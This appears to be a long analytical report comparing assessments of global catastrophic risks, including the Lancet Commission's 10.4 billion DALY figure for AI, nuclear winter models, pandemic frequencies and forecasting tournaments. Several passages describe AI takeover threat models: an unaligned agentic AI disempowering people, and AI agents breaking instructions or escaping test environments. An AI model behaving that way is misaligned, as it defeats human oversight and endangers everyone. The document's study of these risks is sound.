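The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its findings at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its co-chairs were Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund. When Murray announced the project, he named pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, high body mass index and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. The original plan did not include AI, but he left room for other threats that might emerge (IHME, 2022).

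The Commission's 35 members chose 17 threats from hundreds of candidates, according to NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*. Each threat had to be capable of causing an enormous loss of health between 2025 and 2100, and some policy, investment or invention had to be able to reduce it. The Commission measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It classed 15 of the threats as major catastrophic ones because each could account for more than a billion DALYs by 2100, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*.

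Those fifteen include climate change, conventional war and naturally occurring pandemics, but also smoking, obesity, high blood pressure, poor mental health, low educational attainment and cuts in health aid. Many are everyday causes of death that RAND's team thought the usual definition of a catastrophe must exclude. The Commission used "catastrophic" to describe the total amount of health lost, whether over a week or 75 years. AI's presence on this list, which also includes alcohol, therefore doesn't mean that the commissioners expect a sudden disaster.

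The Commission credits only the other two threats, nuclear conflict and "malicious use" of AI, with "extinction potential". For nuclear conflict, the main reason is famine. A large exchange could put enough particles into the atmosphere to block sunlight, and crops would then fail in countries far from the fighting. For AI, the most prominent reason in the press coverage is help with biological weapons. An editorial in *The Lancet*, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, describes the likelihood of both dangers as low, so "extinction potential" is a judgement about how bad the worst case could be.

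### Loss of control under "malicious use"

The Commission describes how people could maliciously use AI to design biological weapons, make nuclear weapons autonomous, or attack hospitals and banks with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The "final pathway", as quoted by Common Dreams, is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". In this case an AI system sets itself intermediate goals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people, especially if it gains access to financial networks or key infrastructure.

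That last case could happen without anyone using AI maliciously. The Commission's heading "malicious use" therefore covers both what this report calls hostile deployment and what it calls uncontrolled deployment. Newspaper readers would have had trouble noticing this. NDTV, for instance, described the threat as AI that people deliberately use to cause harm. A government that took the label literally might concentrate on terrorists and criminals and ignore whether companies can shut down their own systems.

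The categories also overlap. The Commission's list of ways a nuclear conflict could start includes "AI deployment of nuclear weapons", and its list of AI dangers includes autonomous nuclear weapons, so an AI system that launched missiles would belong under both. The pandemic category covers only natural pandemics. If a terrorist engineered an epidemic with AI, it would fall under AI, but if he did so without AI, it would have no obvious place among the seventeen categories. The way the commissioners defined the categories partly explains why AI looks like such a large risk and engineered pathogens such a small one.

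### The figure of 10.4 billion

The Commission estimates that malicious use of AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life worldwide by 2100. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reported that this is about the same as the figure for natural pandemics or for obesity.

The estimates rest on very different evidence. Obesity is already rising in every country, and doctors can observe its effects on the heart and other organs. For AI, the commissioners acknowledge that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened. They worked with forecasters, whose estimates of the risk showed "wide divergence". *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a CSIS page introducing a podcast with Murray before the launch, calls AI a "wildcard" beside the other factors.

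The 10.4 billion figure for AI also can't be compared directly with the 1.89 billion that Asianet Newsable gives for climate change, so the two figures don't show that AI is five and a half times as serious. The AI figure is the Commission's estimate of the loss from the threat itself. The climate figure is the health that the world would save by limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of letting it reach 4.4°C, which leaves out the harm that would happen even at 1.8°C. A fair comparison would need either the total for climate change or the part of the 10.4 billion that a particular set of AI policies could prevent.

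### How a small probability becomes billions of lost years

A simple calculation shows how an event that will probably never happen can equal obesity on this scale. The numbers that follow are an illustration and are not the Commission's. The expected loss is:

Expected DALYs = deaths × healthy years lost per death × probability

If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, and they would otherwise have had an average of 40 healthy years left, the loss would be 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). If the chance of this happening by 2100 is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 3.2 billion DALYs. The table repeats the calculation for smaller disasters and other probabilities.

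| Deaths | DALYs lost if it happens | Expected DALYs at 0.1% | Expected DALYs at 1% | Expected DALYs at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 400 million | 400,000 | 4 million | 40 million |
| 800 million | 32 billion | 32 million | 320 million | 3.2 billion |
| 8 billion | 320 billion | 320 million | 3.2 billion | 32 billion |

A disaster that kills 10 million people is clearly a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, but it would not reach the Commission's threshold of a billion DALYs even if it were certain to happen. Someone who expects AI to contribute to nothing worse than an ordinary terrorist epidemic would have no reason to put it on a list with this threshold. AI is included because of the small chance of a far larger disaster.

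On the same assumptions, an expected loss of 10.4 billion DALYs corresponds to a 3.25 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Other combinations give the same total, such as a 10 per cent chance of losing 800 million people together with a 2.25 per cent chance of losing everyone. Counting people not yet born lowers the probability required. If 8 billion people, including many not yet born, would otherwise have been alive and healthy in each of the 70 years after the disaster, extinction means the loss of 560 billion healthy years, and a probability of less than 2 per cent gives the same expected loss.

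The Commission's stated method starts from IHME's Global Burden of Disease study, a large collection of data on illness and death, and forecasts how many healthy years each threat could take. That works directly for smoking or high blood pressure, but no such data exist for an AI catastrophe, so the commissioners had to turn to the forecasters, including participants in the tournaments that a later section describes. Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* stresses that the assessment does not predict that either extinction-level event will occur. That fits with reading the 10.4 billion as an expected loss. It can hardly be the worst case, because extinction would take about thirty times as many healthy years.

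Disagreement among forecasters therefore changes the estimate greatly. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 320 million DALYs and AI drops off the list. If another puts it at 10 per cent, the expected loss is 32 billion, about three times the figure for obesity. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities is about 5 per cent, which gives roughly 16 billion DALYs. The geometric mean, which forecasting researchers often prefer for numbers that differ by large factors, is 1 per cent and gives 3.2 billion. A routine choice of statistics could thus multiply or divide the figure of 10.4 billion by five, so it is much less precise than its decimal place suggests.

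The same arithmetic may explain why asteroids and supervolcanoes, two of RAND's six risks, are missing from the Commission's seventeen. Willis and colleagues report that an asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in 10 million years. Over 75 years, the chance is about 1 in 130,000. Even if such an impact killed everyone, the expected loss would be only about 2.4 million DALYs. Supereruptions are more frequent, but they might not pass the Commission's second test because RAND's team knew of no credible way to prevent one.

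Expected DALYs are a reasonable way to compare threats if the aim is to save as much healthy life as possible before 2100, but they leave out how certain a loss is and what happens after that date, and many people care about both. Obesity will almost certainly cause a steady loss of healthy life that adds up to billions of years. On the assumptions above, AI will most likely cause no loss but might cause one thirty times as large. A health minister can budget for the first kind of loss but needs something more like insurance or a safety rule for the second. The count also stops in 2100, whereas Bostrom regards extinction as far worse than a disaster that kills most people because it also prevents all later generations. On the Commission's measure, the death of 8 billion people is only ten times as bad as the death of 800 million.

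According to The Lancet's editorial, the Commission's purpose was to prompt governments to act, and CNN reports that ranking the threats was not the goal. Still, World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* advertised a "New Framework for Prioritizing Action", and people will use figures in a common unit to set priorities whatever the editors intended. For AI in particular, the classification as a threat with extinction potential is more informative to a policymaker than the number, because the number depends heavily on which forecasters the Commission asked.

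### Lists that count AI differently

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers AI only in military decision-making. It raises the concern that faster processing leaves commanders less time for judgement, and identifies the use of AI in nuclear command as the most serious long-term risk. The foundation's 2015 report listed AI in general as one of twelve risks, with a focus on superintelligence. The 2026 report has no separate entry for chatbots that help terrorists or for civilian systems that escape control.

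The narrower scope does not necessarily mean that the Global Challenges Foundation considers the other dangers unreal. The foundation asks specialists to write about how the world governs each risk. Its contributor on military AI came from Northeastern University and a global commission on responsible military AI, and its contributor on asteroids came from the United Nations office for outer space. Armed forces are an obvious subject for a report about agreements between governments. Such a chapter would be harder to write about a risk that has no treaty or United Nations office yet.

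The World Economic Forum uses a much looser standard. The 2023 edition of its *Global Risks Report*, as quoted by Willis and colleagues, defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", which would include a deep recession. For the 2026 edition, the Forum asked more than a thousand experts in business, government and universities how severe they expected each of 33 risks to be. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list. Three environmental risks and misinformation ranked above it over ten years.

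These ranks show that well-informed people expect AI to cause serious trouble within a decade. They show much less about catastrophe, because the heading could include job losses as well as deaths, and respondents who gave AI the same severity might have had quite different events in mind. The ranks also don't show how far apart the risks are, so the risk in fifth place might be nearly as severe as the first or much less severe.

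The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. The closer the hands are to midnight, the nearer the Bulletin's experts think humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 they moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Their statement discussed AI along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. Their concerns about AI included its military use, especially in nuclear command, and its contribution to misinformation.

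The Doomsday Clock began as a warning about nuclear war, and experts still set it by judgement rather than by formula. Because a single setting covers all the dangers, nobody can work out how much of its four-second move towards midnight was due to AI. The seconds also don't translate into a probability. The clock is useful as a record of whether a particular group of experts thinks things are getting better or worse, and that group now includes AI in its assessment.

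### Why the results differ

| Assessment | Name for the AI risk | Period | Measure | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: Willis and colleagues (2024) | Artificial intelligence | 30 years, with trends for the next decade | Four kinds of consequence and the quality of evidence | Multiplies other risks; probably increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Lancet Commission (2026), as reported by CNN | Malicious use of AI, including loss of control | 2025 to 2100 | DALYs | About 10.4 billion; extinction potential |
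| Global Challenges Foundation (2026 edition) | AI in military decision-making | No fixed period | Expert essay | One of five risks |
| World Economic Forum (2026) | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Two and ten years | Severity in an expert survey | 30th, then fifth |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) | AI, among several dangers | No fixed period | Experts' collective judgement | No separate result; the clock stands at 85 seconds to midnight |

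The time period explains some of the differences. Respondents to the Forum's survey rank AI 25 places higher over ten years than over two. If the chance of extinction over 75 years were 3.25 per cent, as in the illustration, and the risk were the same every year, the chance would be 1.3 per cent over 30 years and less than 0.1 per cent over two. If most of the danger came from systems that nobody has built yet, the short-term figures would be lower still. RAND found no compelling evidence of a takeover within 30 years, while the Lancet Commission's alarm is about the whole century, so their positions conflict less than they first appear to.

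They also differ on what to do when there is no data. RAND's team thought a probability would mislead, so they described mechanisms and rated the evidence. The Commission needed a figure in DALYs to compare AI with smoking, so it got one from people willing to guess. Without a number, an official with a fixed budget cannot tell whether AI deserves a tenth of the money or half. But an official who is given a figure for AI may forget that it isn't based on any recorded deaths, whereas the figure for smoking is based on millions.

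Finally, each list had its own criteria for inclusion. Congress put emerging technologies into RAND's remit, the Lancet Commission required a threat that someone could reduce, and the Global Challenges Foundation was looking for problems of international governance. AI's appearance on all five lists is therefore weaker evidence than five separate discoveries of the same danger would be. The lists also share some of their sources. Willis and colleagues took the probabilities they reported for an AI catastrophe from surveys of AI researchers and a study of 80 forecasters, and the Lancet Commission also relied on forecasters. None of the five organisations measured the risk independently of existing expert opinion.

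## The historical record and physical models behind the other risks

Experts on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change also disagree about the worst cases, but they have evidence besides expert opinion. They can count past epidemics, study the times when nuclear war nearly started, and calculate how much the planet would warm or cool. All of this evidence is weaker for larger disasters.

### Pandemics

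The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed between 20 and 100 million people, and AIDS has killed more than 40 million since the 1980s. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed a third or more of the people in Europe. Researchers therefore don't need a theory to establish that a pandemic can be a global catastrophe, and can start by estimating how often to expect one.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 395 epidemics that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They left out later epidemics, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, because they wanted to know how diseases behave when medicine does not interfere. They compared the epidemics by intensity:

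Intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

The 1918 pandemic killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. In a world of 8 billion, that rate would mean about 46 million deaths a year.

Marani and colleagues found that epidemic intensities follow a power law, which means that extreme values become rare only slowly. An epidemic ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare. They combined this curve with the number of epidemics that broke out between 2000 and 2019 to estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as the one in 1918 should occur about once every 877 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 730 to 1,081 years. One that kills at the rate COVID-19 had reached by mid-2021 should occur about once every 129 years. New diseases may emerge more often as people disturb animal habitats. If they emerged three times as often, the interval for a pandemic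 like that of 1918 would fall to 292 years.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The original version of Marani and colleagues' paper put the average interval between pandemics like that of 1918 at 400 years, and between those like COVID-19 at 59 years. Those figures still circulate. The corrected version fits the same curve to the same epidemics, but its intervals are more than twice as long.

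The curve also cannot be extended indefinitely. If it were, it would imply that an epidemic intense enough to kill everyone within a year should occur about every 35,000 years, although humans have existed for some 300,000 years. Marani and colleagues do not claim this. The curve presumably bends somewhere, since diseases run out of people to infect and survivors become immune, but the point where it bends cannot be estimated from the record, which contains no epidemic that intense.

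The record of past epidemics cannot be used to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens. The estimate assumes that future epidemics will have the same spread of intensities as past ones, and that new diseases will keep emerging at a rate researchers can observe. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host is often a handicap. Someone designing a weapon could try to make a germ both contagious and deadly, and could release it in several cities at once. The frequency of such attacks would depend on how many people had the skill and the motive, which researchers cannot infer from four centuries of plague and cholera. The figure of 877 years therefore applies only to natural pandemics and puts no limit on the total risk.

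### Accidents and close calls with nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers can't calculate the frequency of nuclear wars the way Marani and colleagues did for epidemics. They study accidents and close calls instead. The Lancet Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one close call every three years, according to Common Dreams.

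One of the best-known nuclear false alarms happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. They had reason to fear an attack, because relations with the United States were very bad and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier.

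Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later admitted that he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

One can take this story as evidence either that the safeguards worked, since the procedure included a person who was able to doubt the machine, or that the world depended on who happened to be on duty. The count of 21 close calls does not settle which is right. If each had the same chance *p* of leading to war, the chance of getting through all of them would be (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is greater than about 13 per cent. The record therefore makes a higher *p* unlikely, but it leaves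 a wide range open. The chance of getting through all 21 would be about 98 per cent if *p* were 1 in 1,000 and about 11 per cent if it were 1 in 10, so the record fits the lower figure better without ruling out the higher one. At one close call every three years, a chance of 1 in 10 would mean a nuclear war about every 30 years, and 1 in 1,000 would mean one about every 3,000 years.

Even this calculation is generous, because some close calls were much more dangerous than others and governments have probably kept some secret. Close calls are most useful for showing how a war could start. Officials learned from the 1983 case that a satellite can report an attack that isn't happening, which also matters for the debate about AI in nuclear command.

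### Famine after a nuclear war

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed about 213,000 people by the end of 1945, according to *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, an editorial by medical journal editors and disarmament campaigners (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). The editorial puts the world's present stock at 12,331 nuclear warheads, of which about 2,100 are ready for launch within minutes. A war that used a small part of that stock could kill tens of millions of people directly, but whether it would kill billions depends mainly on the smoke it produced.

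The theory of *nuclear winter* describes how a nuclear war could cause crops to fail even in countries that took no part in it. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and if the fires are intense enough, the hot air carries soot many kilometres up. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it further, into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years, so the ground cools and crops fail.

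In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery scientists estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, used the resulting temperatures, sunlight and rainfall to calculate harvests and fish catches, and worked out how many people each country could feed. The table gives five of the six cases. The first four represent a war between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. Famine deaths are totals by the end of the second year, out of a world population of 6.7 billion.

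| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war modelled, average temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15°C, and calories from the main crops fall by about 90 per cent within four years.

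The deaths in the table also depend on how people respond. The modellers assumed that countries stop trading food and have eaten their stores by the end of the first year, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. They did not include hardier crops, greenhouses or foods such as seaweed. They also calculated that if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Estimated deaths for that amount of soot therefore range from 2.5 billion to, in principle, none. Equal sharing is hardly realistic, since hundreds of millions of people go hungry in normal years, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on politics.

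Scientists dispute how much soot a nuclear war would produce. The 2022 team took the amounts from earlier work and put them straight into the upper atmosphere, so they could not use their model to test whether a war would produce that much. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, found large uncertainties about how much there is to burn in a modern city, whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove on the way up. Cities burned in the Second World War may be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

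The committee also thought that earlier studies often assumed wars that were too large. It proposed 2,000 warheads for a major exchange between great powers, less than half the number in the last row of the table. The committee did no modelling and gave no death toll of its own. Each step of the estimate adds uncertainty, so the death toll, which is calculated last, is the least certain result.

Some physical evidence supports the middle of the chain. After the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020, smoke rose into the stratosphere, warmed in the sun, climbed higher and circled the globe for months, much as the models predict. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest case in the table.

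Nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk regardless of who is right about soot, because direct deaths alone exceed 10 million in every row of the table. Soot matters for the more extreme claim that nuclear war could cause human extinction, but even in the worst case in the table, more than a billion people survive.

### How far the climate could warm

For climate change, physics limits the range of outcomes. The central quantity is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A rough formula gives the warming for other amounts:

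Warming = *S* × log₂(*C* ÷ 280)

*S* is the sensitivity, *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is the concentration before industrialisation. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a best estimate of 3°C for *S* and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. If carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million and stayed there, the formula would give 3.3°C to 5.3°C of warming across that range. Researchers have essentially ruled out a sensitivity below 1.5°C but are less sure about the upper end.

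Kemp and colleagues reported that the world was on course for 2.1°C to 3.9°C of warming by 2100. They warned that many models leave out processes that could add to this, such as the release of greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost. One simulation suggested that certain cloud layers could break up at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide and add about 8°C, though they call such effects largely speculative.

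They complain mainly that researchers have neglected the worst cases. There are few estimates of the total damage from warming of 3°C or more, and fewer studies of how one failure might set off another, such as when a cyclone destroys the power supply just before a deadly heatwave. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9 per cent had a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict. Yet the damage could rise steeply with warming. The yearly chance that the four main maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their production is 7 per cent at 2°C but 86 per cent at 4°C.

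Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study such scenarios but denied that the scenarios were neglected. They argued that public debate and the United Nations climate panel's reports already give too much attention to extreme cases, such as the very-high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. Both complaints can be true, because a researcher can use a very hot scenario without asking whether governments would survive it.

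There are good reasons to think warming is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Kemp and colleagues project that by 2070 about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. That would be a disaster, but most people would still live somewhere cooler, and people would have decades to move or change what they grow. Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000.

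Kemp and colleagues are more worried about indirect routes, such as a war over scarce food or a hotter world failing to recover from some other disaster. Physics can't rule out these routes, but it provides no evidence that they lead to extinction. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the closest attempts to study the question have been popular science books.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

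Humanity's survival so far is a biased guide to its risk of extinction, because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Bostrom raised this problem, called an *observation selection effect*, about natural hazards.

Suppose the chance of human extinction is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent per century, and nobody knows which. The chance that humanity survives ten centuries is about 90 per cent in the first case (0.99¹⁰) and about 0.1 per cent in the second (0.5¹⁰). But in either case, any historian alive at the end will find ten centuries without an extinction. The record therefore does not help the historian work out which of the two chances is correct.

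Some philosophers object that the historian has overlooked the evidence of their own existence, which is over 900 times as likely in the safe world as in the dangerous one. Probability theorists have not settled whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way. Until they do, a record of survival is a poor basis for confidence.

The bias is much weaker for disasters that leave many survivors. If a pandemic like that of 1918 had struck in 1960, many people would still be here to remember it, so its absence is ordinary evidence of how often such pandemics occur. Most possible nuclear wars would also have left people to record them. The formula used above for close calls shows that 80 years without a nuclear war make an annual chance above about 4 per cent unlikely. Researchers can also look for records that don't depend on anyone's survival, such as the craters that a period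 of heavy bombardment would have left on the Moon.

### Which of these tools work for AI

There have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and a few years without one is very little evidence that the risk is low, even for disasters that would leave survivors. Applied to the roughly four years since chatbots came into wide use, the same formula rules out only an annual chance above about 53 per cent. Marani and colleagues' method of counting smaller events and extending the curve upwards would work for AI only if large failures came from the same process as small ones. That is doubtful because developers keep replacing the systems with more capable ones.

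Historical frequencies are more useful where AI multiplies an existing risk. If a terrorist used AI to make a known pathogen, epidemiologists would already know a good deal about how it spreads and whom it kills. They would need new evidence only about how much AI had helped. No such record exists for an AI system that acts on its own goals.

Near misses might also be useful evidence about AI risk, since AI systems have already broken their instructions in tests and in real use. But to call an event a near miss, one has to know what it nearly caused. In 1983 the missiles, the targets and the plans for retaliation all existed, so it is fairly clear what could have followed if Petrov had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him. When an AI agent escapes a test environment, nobody can say as confidently how many more steps it would have taken to cause mass death. The incident may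 still reveal a fault worth fixing, as the 1983 false alarm did.

Physical limits also apply to AI, since AI systems need chips and electricity, and a virus made with their help still takes time to spread. But AI risk has no equivalent of climate sensitivity. Engineers have no formula for estimating harm from computing power, although they can predict fairly well how much extra computing power will improve a model's ability to predict text.

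Research on nuclear winter shows that people can study a disaster that has never happened. Its modellers linked processes that scientists had observed separately, including fires, smoke in the stratosphere and harvests after volcanic eruptions. AI researchers can also test separate steps towards a catastrophe, but they would find it harder to combine them because they have no agreed model of how a capable system, its operators and everyone else would react to one another. Nuclear winter modellers had a similar difficulty predicting how people would trade and share food, but that difficulty arose only after many steps that they could model with physics.

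## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases or from physics, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The estimates differ enormously, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because researchers have asked different groups different questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and most of the others specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate. The superforecasters had built their record on questions whose answers were known within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist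 who pioneered research on superforecasters and helped to run the tournament, had doubted that longer-range forecasts would be much use.

Participants estimated the chance of two outcomes by 2100. A *catastrophe* meant that at least 10 per cent of all people, about 800 million, would die within five years. *Extinction* meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

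Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described ordinary tournaments as badly suited to such questions because feedback comes so slowly. As a supplement, they proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If forecasters expect one another to think hard about the evidence, their best strategy is to do the same. However, the method can't correct a mistake that everybody shares, and it gives people a reason to stay close to the consensus. The tournament used it alongside prizes for accurate short-range forecasts and persuasive explanations.

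The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the main results in 2023. The table shows each group's median forecasts. In the first three rows, the experts are specialists in the subject of that row.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
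| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The experts thought AI was the most likely of the three to cause either catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one, but still ranked AI first for extinction. Dividing their median estimate for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives about 18 per cent for AI and about 2 per cent for nuclear war. Ratios of medians are rough, but these suggest that even the more sceptical group thought an AI catastrophe unusually likely to end in extinction. This is consistent with research on nuclear famine, in which more than a billion people survive the worst war modelled.

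The experts' estimates for AI are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Even the lower extinction estimate, about 1 in 260, is high for an event that would kill eight billion people. Either estimate would therefore justify cheap precautions, so the disagreement matters more for expensive ones, such as halting the development of more capable systems. It also matters to anyone who turns such forecasts into a single figure, as the Lancet Commission did.

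### Why debate did not close the gap

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even the most active ones, and even though they were offered money for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good answers.

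Some of the reasons were practical. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled long written threads among a dozen mostly anonymous users. One had waited more than a week for replies and forgotten the arguments by the time they came. Others had wanted to talk by voice. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so many of the mixed teams lost much of their expertise.

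The participants also reasoned in different ways. Forecasters who take the "outside view" start from how often similar events have happened, and they arrive at a low probability because people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. Those who take the "inside view" reason about how a catastrophe could happen, asking whether companies will build systems more capable than people and whether anyone will be able to control them. Neither kind of argument easily settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether advanced AI is comparable to the earlier false alarms.

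The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. They expected similar developments for some years but disagreed about the eventual outcome, so they could not expect an early test of who was right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason the disagreement persisted. Four months of argument ought to move people who are simply weighing evidence, but people may instead look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when no result that could prove them wrong is due in their lifetime.

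*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes another, smaller attempt in 2023 with 22 people chosen for their strong views. After about eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent among the worried participants and about 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. Neither figure had changed much. The two sides were much closer when asked about the next thousand years, and the sceptics also thought a very bad outcome quite possible over that period. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive slowly enough for people to adapt, at least in this century.

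Tournament participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. This correlation seems to reflect a general disposition to see the world as fragile or robust, since specialist knowledge of AI can't explain it.

### How accurate the participants have been so far

The tournament also included questions that would resolve within a few years, partly to find out whose judgement deserved more trust. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

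Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The organisers looked up the probability that participants had given to the results AI systems later achieved on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
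| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' greater accuracy on AI does not by itself show that their higher estimates of risk are better, because they were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts had also expected a larger fall in the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They seem to have expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which would explain both results.

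The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks such as extinction, so the results so far give no reason to prefer either the 3 per cent or the 0.4 per cent estimate.

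The surprises about AI may still be a reason for the participants to revise their own estimates, and a little probability theory puts a limit on how far. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave fast progress a chance of 10 per cent and AI extinction a chance of 0.4 per cent. If every path to extinction required fast progress, then learning that progress had been fast would raise the estimate to:

0.4% ÷ 10% = 4%

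That is the most the estimate could rise on this evidence, and the increase would be smaller if slower progress could also end in extinction. A forecaster who thought the whole run of successes much less likely than 10 per cent could raise their estimate further. The calculation also shows that a forecast about benchmarks is a poor substitute for one about risk, because two people can agree that AI will win gold medals in mathematics and disagree completely about whether a system that wins them is dangerous.

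More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by then. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

### A Delphi study with a much lower threshold

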